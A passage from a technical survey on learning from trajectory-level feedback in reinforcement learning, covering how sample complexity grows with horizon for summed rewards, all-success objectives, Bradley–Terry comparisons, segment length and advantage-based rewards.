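In every row after the first, the learner sees only feedback on whole trajectories, yet the power of H ranges from 2 to 4. Changing one lever shifts the return by the same Δ in each of these rows, but they differ in how much noise surrounds that shift and in whether the noise grows with the length of the episode. Summation alone therefore does not determine the power of H, and attributing the extra factor to compression is misleading because it depends on how much noise the label model allows.

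When γ = 1 and H exceeds 8, a yes-or-no comparison is more informative than a numerical total with independent noise. This is because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the judge responds to the true average rewards along each trajectory, so randomness in the individual rewards does not affect the answers. If the judge saw only the rewards that occurred, that randomness would affect the answers, and the number of comparisons needed would again grow as H³.

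The row for γ = 1 also depends on the judge comparing trajectories with similar returns. With H = 100 and ε = 1, the hardest gap is about 0.044, and the returns of two random trajectories typically differ by only 0.3. In general, they differ by about 3ε/√H, so the calculation holds when ε is small compared with √H. With larger gaps, the link starts to flatten, but the good levers are also easier to identify.

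Research on bandits supports the same powers of H. The earlier regret rates for a chain where the learner chooses the levers correspond to H²/ε² rounds with per-step feedback and H⁴/ε² with only totals. *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization* (2012) conjectured a rate for totals that works out to H³/ε² rounds, which is the rate for independent noise. *Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization* disproved it by adding the same random amount to every loss in a round.

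An H⁴ dependence can therefore arise even when the label is an ordinary sum of rewards instead of pass-or-fail, if the rewards rise and fall together. For instance, bad weather can make every part of a drive worse.

The calculation covers only this one chain, where the learner has no transitions to learn and the coin flips make the levers in different rooms independent. When the transitions are unknown, per-step feedback can require H³/ε² trajectories. Totals with independent noise also need H³ on the chain, so in the worst case they might require no extra power of H over per-step feedback, or they might require more if a harder environment combines unknown transitions with summed rewards. Neither the calculation nor Ren and Xie's lower bound rules out either possibility. The result also depends on the objective being a sum. If an episode counts as a success only when every lever is right,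 the same chain requires exponentially many trajectories.

### From totals to comparisons

Ren and Xie extend OPAC to Bradley–Terry comparisons between pairs of trajectories drawn independently from the behaviour policy. The only change to the algorithm is that it replaces the squared label error with the logistic loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the judge's answers.

Like FREEHAND, OPAC does not need the overall level of the returns, because it scores each policy relative to the data. In the proof, Ren and Xie subtract the average error before applying the lemma, which gives

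(average of f(τ) under π − average of f(τ) under μ)² ≤ H × C_sa × variance of f(τ) under μ.

Comparisons can measure the variance because it is half the mean squared error in the return differences between pairs of independent trajectories. The proof therefore does not need the step in which Jia and colleagues joined the two trajectories.

The leading term in the number of comparisons is

(1 + 1/α) × H⁴ × C_sa / ε²,

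where α is γ²/2 times the smallest slope of the link. In terms of the flatness constant, 1/α is 2κ/γ². The bound therefore contains κ to the first power, not κ² as in the bound of Zhan and colleagues for fixed datasets.

Ren and Xie say the result preserves the horizon dependence up to constants of the preference model, but these constants depend on γ and H. The table, which omits coverage and logarithmic factors, shows how much this matters for the two judges in the earlier calculation.

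| Judge | 1/α | Bound from the theorem | Needed on the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | about 2e^H | e^H × H⁴/ε² | H²/ε² |
| γ = 1/H | about 10H² | H⁶/ε² | H⁴/ε² |

For the dull judge, with γ = 1/H, the theorem's extra factor of H² comes from OPAC using the same weight β for the Bellman error and the preference loss. With a shared weight, the proof multiplies the judge's 1/α by the H³ in the Bellman error, although the judge's answers have no bearing on whether the critic's ratings are consistent. If the two penalties have separate weights, the same proof gives a sum of two terms:

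H⁴ × C_sa / ε² + c × H × C_sa / (αε²).

Here c is another constant of the preference model, about 7 for this judge. Since 1/α is about 10H², the second term is of order H³. The dull judge therefore requires the same power of H as fitting rewards to totals, and Ren and Xie's description of the result is accurate.

Separate weights do not remove the exponential factor for the sharp judge, because the bound still uses the smallest possible slope of the link. That makes the bound far too pessimistic for the chain with the hardest gap, where the best and worst trajectories differ by only about 4ε.

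## When the cost grows exponentially with the horizon

The bounds for summed rewards grow polynomially with the horizon H, apart from an exponential factor that can arise when a sharp judge makes the link function flat. These bounds rest on assumptions about the label, the states and the data, and if one of them fails, a learner may need exponentially many trajectories or comparisons. Per-step feedback would remove the exponential growth in some cases, but in others the task is hard whatever feedback the learner gets.

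### When only a perfect episode counts

Ren and Xie study an objective they call all-success, in which a trajectory is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Each step has a reward of 0 or 1, and the trajectory's value is the product of these rewards instead of their sum.

Their lower bound again uses a chain with a hidden sequence of right levers and coin-flip data, so C_sa is 2 and C_traj is 2^H. This time the label has no noise, and it is 1 only if the learner pulled all the right levers. The proof has four steps:

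1. Take any two hidden sequences. A trajectory that matches neither of them gets the label 0 in both cases, so it cannot help to tell them apart. A coin-flip trajectory matches one of the two with probability 2/2^H.
2. In a dataset of n trajectories, the probability that at least one label differs between the two cases is therefore at most 2n/2^H.
3. If no label differs, the learner has the same data in both cases and returns the same policy. Write down the lever that this policy pulls most often in each room. The resulting sequence can match at most one of the two hidden sequences. Under the other, the policy pulls the right lever at most half the time in at least one room, so it loses at least 1/2.
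4. Averaging over the two cases gives an expected loss of at least ¼ × (1 − 2n/2^H) for at least one of them.

With n = 2^H/4 trajectories, the loss is still at least 1/8.

| | H = 10 | H = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible lever sequences | 1,024 | 1.07 billion |
| Trajectories that still leave a loss of at least 1/8 | 256 | 268 million |
| Trajectories for an even chance of seeing one success | 710 | 744 million |

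The bound of 1/8 understates the loss. Each trajectory is right for only one hidden sequence, so any policy's chances of success under all 2^H sequences add up to 1. After n trajectories, the learner's chance of success, averaged over the possible sequences, is therefore at most (n + 1)/2^H. With ten rooms and 256 trajectories, the average loss is at least 0.749.

Choosing its own trajectories would help the learner very little. Each failed attempt rules out only the sequence it tried, so even a learner that never repeats a sequence needs about 512 attempts on average for ten rooms and 537 million for thirty. Comparisons don't help either if the judge considers only whether each trajectory succeeded. Two trajectories' success labels are enough to simulate this judge's answer, so n comparisons give no more information than 2n labels.

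A better behaviour policy greatly reduces the number of trajectories needed. If it pulls the right lever 90% of the time in each of thirty rooms, about one trajectory in 24 succeeds, and a single success reveals the whole sequence. The number needed still grows exponentially with H, but each extra room multiplies it by about 1.1 instead of 2.

Per-step feedback removes the exponential cost, since one episode again reveals the right lever in every room. When transitions are random, the learner can estimate each state-action pair's success rate and transitions separately, then plan to maximize the chance of an episode without failures. Ren and Xie show that the usual method of working backwards from the last step also works for this objective.

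A judge who gives credit for partial success would also help. If the judge prefers whichever trajectory has fewer wrong levers, the comparisons depend on a sum again and the earlier polynomial bounds apply. In the chain, the policy with the highest sum also has the highest chance of success, but in other problems the two objectives can favour different policies. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99% of the time. It averages 99 correct steps, but all 100 are correct in only 37% of cases. A policy that makes exactly one mistake in every episode would have the same average and never succeed. A policy that is perfect in half its episodes and makes ten mistakes in the rest averages only 95 correct steps, but it succeeds half the time. Emadi suggests training on the sum first, because it is easier to learn, and moving gradually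 to the product as the policy improves.

### How much a label hides

Sums and products are two of many rules for combining rewards into a label. Ren and Xie define two coefficients that measure how hard a rule makes learning.

The reward-process coefficient measures how hard it is to recover per-step rewards from labels. For two candidate reward functions, consider a ratio whose numerator is their mean squared difference at each step in the data, summed over all steps, and whose denominator is the mean squared difference between the labels they predict. The coefficient is the largest such ratio for any two candidates. A large value means that two very different sets of rewards can predict almost the same labels.

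In the all-success chain, two hidden sequences that differ in every room give different rewards in every room, so the numerator is H. The labels differ only for the two trajectories that match one of the sequences, so the denominator is 2/2^H. The coefficient is therefore at least H × 2^(H−1), which is 5,120 for ten rooms and about 16 billion for thirty. For the chain with summed rewards that Ren and Xie used for their H⁴ lower bound, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.

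Ren and Xie prove that the number of labels needed to estimate the per-step rewards to a given accuracy is proportional to this coefficient, up to logarithmic factors. But finding a good policy may not require such estimates. Even for sums, the coefficient is infinite if the candidates include rewards that differ only by harmless reward shaping. The proof for sums avoids the coefficient by using the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma.

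The Bellman inverse coefficient concerns planning, where a learner works backwards and rates each action by combining its reward with the value of what follows. For sums, a reward that is wrong by 0.1 changes this rating by 0.1, and the coefficient is 1. For all-success, the learner multiplies the reward by the chance that every later step succeeds. If the current policy chooses by coin flip, that chance is 1/512 in the first of ten rooms, so succeeding rather than failing in that room changes the rating by only 1/512. The coefficient uses squared differences, so here it is at least 512², or 262,144. It is infinite if some policy is certain to fail later.

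Ren and Xie extend OPAC, their algorithm for fixed datasets, to rules that satisfy certain conditions. The learner must know the rule, and it must be possible to compute the label backwards: at each step, multiply the value of everything that follows by a factor between 0 and 1, then add a term. The factor and the term may depend on that step's reward but must not jump suddenly as the reward changes. If labels are at most 1, the number of trajectories is then of order

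(c₁ × H² × C_sa + c₂ × H⁴) / ε²,

where c₁ is the reward-process coefficient and c₂ is the Bellman inverse coefficient, and constants for the smoothness of the rule are left out.

This is a sufficient condition for efficient learning, but large coefficients do not prove that a task is hard. In the all-success chain, c₂ is infinite for any number of rooms above one, yet ten rooms take only about a thousand trajectories. Ren and Xie point out that c₁ is unnecessary with per-step feedback. Their analysis would still include c₂ in that case, even though one episode with per-step feedback is enough to solve the chain.

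Other rules can hide rewards in different ways. Under a game-over rule, the label is the sum of rewards up to and including the first one that is zero or below. Rewards of 1, 1 and −1 therefore give the same label as ten rewards of 0.1, although per-step rewards would show that the first trajectory failed at its third step.

If the label is the largest single reward in a trajectory, and the final step always earns 1, the label gives no information about the earlier rewards. Ren and Xie use this example to show that c₁ can be infinite. In this example, though, every policy the data cover has a value of 1, so the learner loses nothing by not knowing the earlier rewards.

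### Sums that cancel the useful information

Learning can be exponentially hard in the horizon even when the label is an ordinary sum of rewards. Chen and colleagues study online learning from total rewards and prove a polynomial guarantee and an exponential lower bound under different assumptions about the problem.

The guarantee depends on coverability, C_cov, which measures the best coverage that any dataset could have. Each data distribution has a largest C_sa over all policies, and C_cov is the smallest value this can take across distributions. In the chain of rooms, C_cov is 2, which coin-flip data achieve. With S states per step and A actions, it is at most SA. The guarantee requires only that a dataset with this coverage could exist in the environment, not that the learner has one.

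Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It picks a critic and a reward function together. The pair should promise a high value from the starting state, fit the labels so far and be consistent with each other.
2. It takes the policy that the critic recommends and runs H episodes. In episode h, it follows this policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest.
3. It adds the H labelled trajectories to its data.

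Switching policies partway through an episode helps with credit assignment. The average return of episodes that switch after step 7 differs from that of episodes that switch after step 6 only because of the action at step 7 and its consequences under the reference policy. If the return is at most 1, the algorithm needs about C_cov × H³/ε² episodes, times the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. This is only about H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with per-step feedback.

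A version for Bradley–Terry preferences compares each of these trajectories with one from the reference policy. Its bound has the same form, except for a constant that grows exponentially with the preference sharpness γ because the link is flat.

Picking the critic and the reward function together is important. Chen and colleagues give an example with two steps, one state per step, and two actions, a and b.

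| | Either lever at step 1 | Lever a at step 2 | Lever b at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Wrong rewards | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Pulling b at the second step gives a total of 0.39 under both sets of rewards. Suppose the learner first fits rewards to the labels and settles on the wrong set. It then chooses b and keeps seeing totals of 0.39, which are consistent with the wrong rewards. It never tries a, so it loses 0.01 in every episode, however long it runs. A learner that chooses rewards and actions together tries a, because the true rewards fit the labels equally well and allow a total of 0.40. Per-step feedback would also prevent the mistake, because the first reward of 0.20 rules out the wrong set.

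When C_cov is too large for the guarantee to be useful, theorists often assume that the rewards have a simple form. For example, each reward might depend only on a weighted sum of d known features. With per-step feedback, this assumption can keep the number of episodes needed small, regardless of the number of states and actions. Chen and colleagues show that it can fail badly at this when the learner sees only each episode's total reward.

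Their example has two steps. At the first, the learner picks one of N directions, which are vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. The second state records which direction it picked. One of the N directions, v, is the best, and the learner does not know which. Let x be the dot product of the chosen direction with v, which measures how closely they align. It is 1 for v itself and at most 2/3 for all the others. The average rewards are

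- step 1: (1 + x + bonus)/3,
- step 2: (1 − x)/3,

where the bonus is x − 2/3 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Only v receives a bonus. The next table shows the average rewards for a few values of x.

| Alignment x with v | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (v itself) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Every direction except v has the same total, because the x in the first reward cancels the −x in the second. A learner that sees only totals has to try directions until it finds v. The number of directions can be as large as 1.5^(d/2), which is about 640 million for d = 100.

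With per-step feedback, the second reward reveals x, which is a linear measurement of v. Without noise, 100 linearly independent measurements would determine v exactly. With noise, the learner needs about d²/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is a million episodes.

This is consistent with the positive result, because C_cov equals N in the example, so the guarantee also grows exponentially with d. It is also consistent with the earlier bounds for totals with linear rewards, because the bonus here makes the first reward slightly nonlinear, and only the nonlinear part remains in the total.

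The separation is exponential in the number of features, but the horizon is only 2. A small change makes it exponential in the horizon too. Instead of picking one of 2^m directions in a single step, the learner makes m choices between two levers and gets no reward until it has finished, so the horizon grows with m. Fitting 2^m directions takes about 3.4m features. The number of episodes needed then grows as m² for a learner with per-step feedback and as 2^m for one that sees only each episode's total reward.

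Chen and colleagues prove the lower bound for totals, but the same example is exponentially hard for comparisons. Two trajectories have different returns only if exactly one of them uses v. Each comparison therefore tests at most two directions, and even with an error-free judge the learner would need a number of comparisons proportional to N. A Bradley–Terry judge with γ = 1 prefers the trajectory with v only 53% of the time, so the learner would need many comparisons even for a pair that includes v.

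### Signals that fade over many stages

Emadi considers processes such as semiconductor manufacturing, where a wafer goes through many stages before a final test. A fixed behaviour policy generates the data. The learner sees the states and actions at every stage, but its only label is whether the wafer passed. Emadi asks whether the learner can tell from the final results if an early step went well or badly.

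Suppose a step leaves the item in either a good or a bad condition. These conditions lead to different distributions over later states, but each further stage makes the two distributions more alike. Emadi measures the difference between them with the χ²-divergence, which adds up the squared differences in probability, each divided by the probability under one of the two distributions. An inequality from information theory guarantees that every stage multiplies this divergence by at most some contraction rate η, which is below 1 if the stage blurs the distinction. If the divergence starts at Δ², then after k stages it is at most

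Δ² × η^k.

To tell two distributions apart, a learner needs a number of samples of roughly one over their divergence. With n samples, it can therefore look back over about

k = ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

stages. Emadi calls this limit the critical horizon. For a production line with 10,000 test wafers and Δ² = 0.2, it is about 47 stages if η = 0.85 and 72 if η = 0.90. A line with 50 stages therefore needs at least one intermediate inspection in the first case and none in the second.

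As an example of η = 0.85, suppose items are either good or bad, and each stage switches the condition of 3.9% of them. After 47 stages, 51.1% of the items that started good are good, compared with 48.9% of those that started bad. For a learner with 5,000 items of each kind, this difference is only about two standard errors.

Adding data extends the critical horizon slowly. At η = 0.85, ten times as many wafers add 14 stages, and looking back over 100 stages takes about 57 million wafers. The benefit of running the process many times from the same intermediate point is even more limited, because the results are correlated. Emadi shows that if the correlation between two runs is 0.1, no number of runs gives more information than ten independent ones.

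Per-step labels remove the exponential growth, since a step's own label doesn't have to pass through later stages. Labeling every step can be expensive, so Emadi works out where to place a limited number of inspections. Each inspection restarts the decay, so the hardest step to evaluate is the one furthest from the next inspection. Even spacing is best if all stages blur the signal equally; otherwise, inspections should be closer together around the stages that blur it more. To keep the number of samples polynomial in H, the number of inspections has to grow at least as fast as H/log H, because the critical horizon grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

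How serious the fading is depends on what causes it. If the later stages erase the difference under every policy, the early step hardly affects the result. In the example with 47 stages, getting the early condition wrong lowers the chance of a good final item by only 2.2 percentage points, so a learner that wants an ε-optimal policy with ε = 0.05 can ignore that single step. Finding out which early step was better would take an amount of data exponential in the horizon, but the learner may not need to know.

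The exponential growth is a real problem if the behaviour policy causes an early action's effect on the label to fade. In the all-success chain, the first lever almost never affects the label when the learner flips coins in the later rooms, but it determines whether the episode succeeds when the learner follows the best policy there.

The bound also applies only to what can be learned about an early step from the final results. If the learner can recognise good and bad items at every stage, it can measure how each stage changes an item's condition and combine these measurements. In the two-condition example, an early step has a large, easily measured effect on the next stage, even though its effect on the final test is tiny. Emadi's limit therefore matters mainly when the learner has detailed readings at each stage but cannot tell from them whether the item is still good.

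Emadi attributes the difference from the polynomial result of Jia and colleagues to coverage growing exponentially with the horizon in this setting. This can happen if each state records in detail everything that has happened to the item, but not if the states are just "good" and "bad", since coin-flip data could cover both at every stage.

### States that record the whole history

C_sa is as large as C_traj when every history leads to its own state, as in text generation. A chain of ten rooms then becomes a tree with 512 possible last rooms, and both ratios are 1,024 if each action in the data was chosen by a coin flip.

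Whether per-step feedback helps here depends on how the rewards after different histories are related. Suppose they are unrelated, and only one lever in one of the last rooms gives a reward. The learner sees only zeros until it finds that lever, whether it receives the rewards one at a time or as a total, and the rewards along one path give no information about the others. Per-step feedback therefore does not shorten the search, which takes about 512 attempts on average with ten steps and 537 million with thirty.

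At the other extreme, the reward may depend only on the step and the lever, even though the state records everything. Ten steps then involve 20 unknown rewards, and a learner given this structure can estimate them from totals or comparisons as easily as in the original chain. C_sa is still 1,024, so a bound that depends on it greatly overstates the difficulty.

The all-success objective lies between these extremes. It isn't a sum when the states are rooms, but it becomes one if the state records the levers pulled so far, because the learner can then receive a single reward of 1 at the end for a perfect record. Using these histories as states raises C_sa from 2 to 2^H, so Ren and Xie's exponential bound is compatible with the polynomial bounds for sums.

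Merging similar histories into one state would reduce the number of states, but the learner has to know which histories are similar. In the original chain, all 512 histories that lead to the tenth room are equivalent because the remaining rewards are the same for each. In the all-success chain, the one history without a mistake forms one group and the other 511 form a second. A learner with per-step feedback can see which group a history belongs to, but a learner that sees only the final label cannot tell until it has found the right levers.

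## Comparing segments or single actions instead

A comparison of whole trajectories is hard to learn from when the two returns are far apart, or when some steps always vary together. The judge can instead compare short segments of two trajectories, or two actions in the same state. If the learner can restart the environment from any state, it can also try an action and observe how the episode ends. These options shift part of the credit assignment from the learner to the judge or the environment.

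### What a shorter segment changes

If each reward is between 0 and 1, the summed rewards of two k-step segments differ by at most k. For a judge with γ = 1, the flatness constant is therefore about 150 for five-step segments and 22,000 for ten-step segments, regardless of episode length.

Comparing segments can also separate the effects of steps that always appear together in whole trajectories. In the dataset where every trajectory ends with a then b, or b then a, comparisons of whole trajectories could not show which action earns the reward. If the judge compares only the last step of each trajectory, the comparisons soon show which action does.

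The drawback is that each answer covers fewer steps. The table is for a chain of a hundred rooms in which the right lever is worth 1 more than the wrong one, with coin-flip data and a judge with γ = 1. The judge compares the same stretch of rooms from two trajectories. The table gives the number of comparisons, calculated from Fisher information, that the learner needs to estimate the gap between the levers in every room with a standard error of 0.1.

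| Rooms per segment | Comparisons needed | Rooms the judge looks at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,000 | 204,000 |
| 10 | 16,000 | 330,000 |
| 100 | 4,200 | 840,000 |

One comparison of whole trajectories gives about as much information as 24 single-room comparisons, but the judge must look at a hundred times as many rooms. Longer segments give less information per room because their summed rewards differ more, which makes the answers more predictable. The loss is modest here because trajectories generated by coin flips tend to have similar returns. If one trajectory came from an expert and the other from coin flips, their returns would differ by about 50 over a hundred rooms, and the answer would be so predictable that it would give almost no information. Over five rooms, the returns would differ by only about 2.5.

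These figures assume that the judge adds up the rewards inside the segment and ignores what happens afterwards. The learner can still recover the per-step rewards and work out the later consequences when it plans. But if the only reward comes at the end of the episode, this judge values all segments from the middle equally, so its comparisons of them contain no information.

### How long should a clip be?

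In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained neural networks on comparisons of clips lasting one to two seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps in simulated robot tasks and 25 in Atari games. Their learner fitted a reward function to the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model while training a policy on the predicted rewards. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. On eight robot tasks, the learner nearly matched one that saw the true rewards after 700 comparisons. The results on Atari, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed.

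To test the value of clips, the researchers cut them to a single step in the robot tasks, using 700 computer-generated answers. Performance changed so much that they judged they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. They generally found longer clips much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame, as in the table above.

Very short clips also used raters' time inefficiently, because raters needed a while just to understand the situation. For longer clips, rating time grew roughly in proportion to length, so Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which this held. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier experiments on whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time.

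The instructions told raters to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which matches the assumption behind the summed-reward model. Raters did not always comply. In the driving game Enduro, they tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and as a result the learner did better than one trained on the game's own score. In Qbert, the learner trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game can be confusing.

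Christiano and colleagues also gave one version of the learner the exact summed reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, it did much worse than the version that learned from comparisons, even though an exact sum contains more information than a comparison. They think the sums were hard for a network to predict because the scale of the rewards varied a lot. The information in a label limits what a learner can achieve, but a more informative label can still work worse with a particular training method.

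Recent experiments do not agree on a best segment length. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) tests three lengths on a robot task called Square. Preference training raised the policy's success rate from 39.3% to 54.3% with 100-step segments, 71.3% with 150-step segments, and 72.0% with 200-step segments. Each of the three results has a spread of about seven points, so the gap between 100 and 150 steps is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The paper's explanation is that the shorter segments often showed only trivial movements.

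*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) finds that segments of 25 and 200 steps work about equally well on most tasks with a simulated walker, contrary to the paper's expectation that longer segments would help. It suggests that walking is repetitive enough for a short segment to show everything that matters.

*LEMUR* (2026), a method for judges with different priorities, still performs well with single-step segments, though segments of 35 or 50 steps do somewhat better. Each judge gets 300 questions at every segment length, so judges assess a fiftieth as much behaviour with single steps as with 50-step segments.

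These results may mean that a segment must be long enough to contain a recognisable piece of behaviour, and that this length depends on the task. None of the three comparisons of length measures how much time or effort a human judge would need, although that was a large part of the original case for clips.

### Judges who look ahead

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose a model for judges who do consider what happens after the segment. The judge adds the rewards before the segment's last step to an estimate of the total reward from that step onwards if the current policy continues. The difference between two segments' totals goes into the Bradley–Terry model. Such a judge would prefer a robot approaching its goal to one moving away, even if their average distance from the goal is the same. The regret-based model also explains this preference, but it requires the judge to know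 the best possible behaviour, whereas this model only requires the judge to extrapolate from the behaviour in the segment.

The judge's forecast of what happens after a segment can be wrong, but errors matter less after longer segments because Assmus and colleagues discount later rewards. With a discount of 1% per step, the forecast has 96% of its full weight after a segment of five steps, 61% after 50 and 14% after 200.

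When segments are long, a few of them can also dominate the estimate. The algorithm reuses segments from an older policy, so it weights each one by how much more likely the new policy is to choose the same actions. This weight is the product of the probability ratios at each step. If the new policy is 5% more likely to choose each action, the weight is 2.7 after 20 steps and 131 after 100. The algorithm clips extreme ratios to limit this effect.

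Assmus and colleagues prove an error bound that is lowest when the segment is neither too short nor too long. A small experiment on segment length showed the same pattern. In robot control and language-model training, their method beat three others in most settings, and its lead grew with the horizon. But the method requires the judge to answer each question several times, and repeated human answers may not be independent.

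Comparing short segments still leaves some credit to assign among the steps within each one. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out that most methods fit scores to whole segments but then use the scores of single steps, which the comparisons do not determine. Their method uses only the segment's total score. It trains the policy to imitate recorded actions and gives every action in a segment the same weight, e^(score/λ), where a smaller λ favours high-scoring segments more strongly. Lancewicki and Mansour's method similarly credits every step with the whole episode's total.

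Taranovic and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on simulated manipulation and locomotion. A program with access to measures such as the true rewards generated the preferences, so the experiments do not test how well the method works with human judges.

### Comparing two actions in the same state

In their paper on fixed datasets, Zhan and colleagues also consider questions about a single decision. For each of the H steps, the dataset has N comparisons of two actions in the same state. The judge prefers action a to action b with probability

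link(Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, b)),

where Q\*(s, a) is again the average total reward from s if the learner takes action a and then plays perfectly. An action's advantage is Q\*(s, a) minus the value of perfect play from s, which is its regret with the sign reversed. The comparisons therefore reveal differences in advantage, and the regret-based model gives the same probabilities for one-step segments that start in the same state.

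The algorithm fits an advantage function to the answers by maximum likelihood, separately for each step, and then picks the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state. It does not need to plan or learn the transitions, because Q\* already includes the consequences of each action.

The number of comparisons needed depends on a flatness constant κ_A, defined over the range of advantages instead of the range of returns. In the hundred-room chain, pulling a wrong lever lowers the return by only 1 because the learner can still pull every later lever correctly. With γ = 1, κ_A is therefore 5.1, whereas κ for whole trajectories is about 3 × 10⁴³.

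Advantages can also be large. If the wrong lever in the first room earned nothing and locked the other 99 rooms, its advantage would be −100 and κ_A would be as large as κ. The bound would then be too pessimistic, because the learner only has to identify the better lever, and the judge would almost always prefer it.

Zhan and colleagues also need an assumption about close decisions. When the learner follows the best policy, the probability of reaching a state where a given action is worse than the best one by less than x is at most (x/m)^b, for some constants m and b. Leaving out a factor that depends on b, the loss is then at most of order

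H × A × (κ_A² × C_act × log(size of the advantage class) / (m²N))^(b/(b+2)).

If no wrong action is ever within m of the best, b is infinite and the number of comparisons grows only as 1/ε. The number grows as 1/ε² when b is 2 and as 1/ε³ when b is 1, so the method improves on the usual rate only if close decisions are rare.

C_act measures coverage. It is finite if the data include the states the best policy visits, the actions it takes there, and every alternative action for comparison. In the chain with coin-flip data, it is at most 2 however many rooms there are. The alternatives are easy to include because the judge can assess an action that nobody has carried out.

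Even under the all-success objective, where an episode counts only if every lever is right, a judge who knows Q\* can keep the number of comparisons from growing exponentially with the number of rooms, because the judge already knows what the learner is trying to find out. If the learner has made no mistakes so far, Q\* is 1 for the right lever and 0 for the wrong one in every room, so a judge with γ = 1 picks the right lever 73% of the time. With thirty rooms, taking the majority of 37 answers per room requires about 1,100 comparisons and identifies all the right levers with a probability of about 96%.

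Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that comparisons in a single state can be easy to collect, since a judge might look at one frame of a video game instead of a whole video. But the judge also has to work out what each action will lead to, which takes much longer than looking at the frame.

Their method fits a policy π directly to the answers, and models the probability that a beats b as the logistic function of

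α × log(π(a|s) / π(b|s)).

If the judge's answers follow a Bradley–Terry model based on Q-values, the best-fitting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α). Khorasani and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal for a common objective that also rewards randomness, if the Q-values include the reward for randomness.

In their control experiments, a program generated each preference by taking two actions from past experience and choosing the one with the higher Q-value, which the learner had estimated from numerical rewards. With these preferences, the method matched or beat a standard reward-based algorithm on six tasks. The result supports the training method, but the experiments did not test whether people can make such comparisons accurately.

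### Using any policy's advantages as rewards

A learner that can restart the environment does not have to rely on a judge's foresight. It can start in a chosen state, take a chosen action, follow some fixed policy μ to the end and record the outcome. Repeating this rollout and averaging the outcomes gives an estimate of Q_μ(s, a), the average total reward from s onwards. Subtracting V_μ(s), the value of following μ from s, gives the action's advantage under μ:

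adv_μ(s, a) = Q_μ(s, a) − V_μ(s).

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy μ, even a bad one, are valid per-step rewards. A policy that maximises the total of these advantages over an episode also maximises the true return.

The proof writes the advantage at step h as

adv_μ(s_h, a_h) = r_h + [average of V_μ(s_{h+1})] − V_μ(s_h),

where r_h is the reward at that step. This is reward shaping with V_μ as the potential, so the intermediate values cancel when we add up the advantages over an episode of any policy π and take the average. All that remains is

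average total advantage under π = value of π − value of μ.

This is the performance difference identity, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. The value of μ does not depend on π, so the total advantage ranks policies in the same order as the true return.

In the ten-room chain, if μ chooses each lever with probability 0.5, the correct lever has an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one −0.5. The best policy's total advantage is 5, which is the gap in value between it and μ.

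The guarantee tolerates errors in the estimates. If their root-mean-square error over the data is e, the final policy's loss is at most

2H√C × e,

plus any loss from imperfect planning. C is the largest coverage ratio for any policy, so the data must cover all policies and not just the best one.

Q-values do not work as rewards in the same way. Jia and colleagues give a two-step counterexample that fits the earlier two-room hall. Moving left or right earns nothing. In the left room, the two levers are worth 1 and 0, and in the right room they are worth 2/3 and 1/2. The policy μ goes left and would pull the worse lever in either room. The table shows the total of each of three kinds of reward along the best route through each room.

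| Reward used | Left, then the better lever | Right, then the better lever |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 |
| Q-value of μ | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
| Advantage of μ | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values goes right and loses 1/3. The Q-value of going right already includes the 1/2 that μ would get in the right room, and the learner counts the lever's reward again when it gets there. The advantage avoids this double counting because it subtracts the 1/2 on arrival.

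The same mistake can occur with human comparisons. Suppose the judge looks ahead and compares single steps by their Q-values, but the learner treats the answers as comparisons of immediate rewards. The learner then recovers the Q-values, up to a constant, and uses them as rewards. The mistake is harmless if the judge compares advantages instead.

The example also shows why the learner has to plan with the advantages instead of picking the highest one in each state. In the hall, the advantage is 0 for going left and 1/2 for going right, so a learner that picks the highest advantage would go right. Picking the highest is enough if the advantages are those of the best policy, as in the model of Zhan and colleagues. For any other policy's advantages, the learner has to plan, so it must know the transitions, as Jia and colleagues assume.

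### Choosing between them

| | Labels needed | What the judge must know | Access to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments of k steps | More as k shrinks if returns are close; fewer if whole returns are far apart | The rewards in the segment, or how the current policy would continue | Recorded trajectories |
| Single actions | Comparisons at every step; the bound depends on the range of advantages | The value of each action followed by perfect play | Recorded states |
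| Rollouts | Outcomes for many state-action pairs; more if outcomes are noisy | How the episode ended | Restarts from chosen states, and known transitions |

The hundred-room chain gives a rough comparison of how many labels each method needs. As calculated earlier, estimating every gap between levers with a standard error of 0.1 takes 16,000 comparisons of ten-room segments. Comparing single actions takes about 51,000, half as many as comparing single-room segments from coin-flip data, because the learner never has to ask about two identical levers.

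The number of rollouts needed depends on μ. If μ chooses levers by coin flip, the later rooms add noise, and the learner needs about 500,000 rollouts even when it sees exact totals. If μ always pulls the same lever in each room, the outcomes have no noise, and two rollouts per room (200 in all) are enough.

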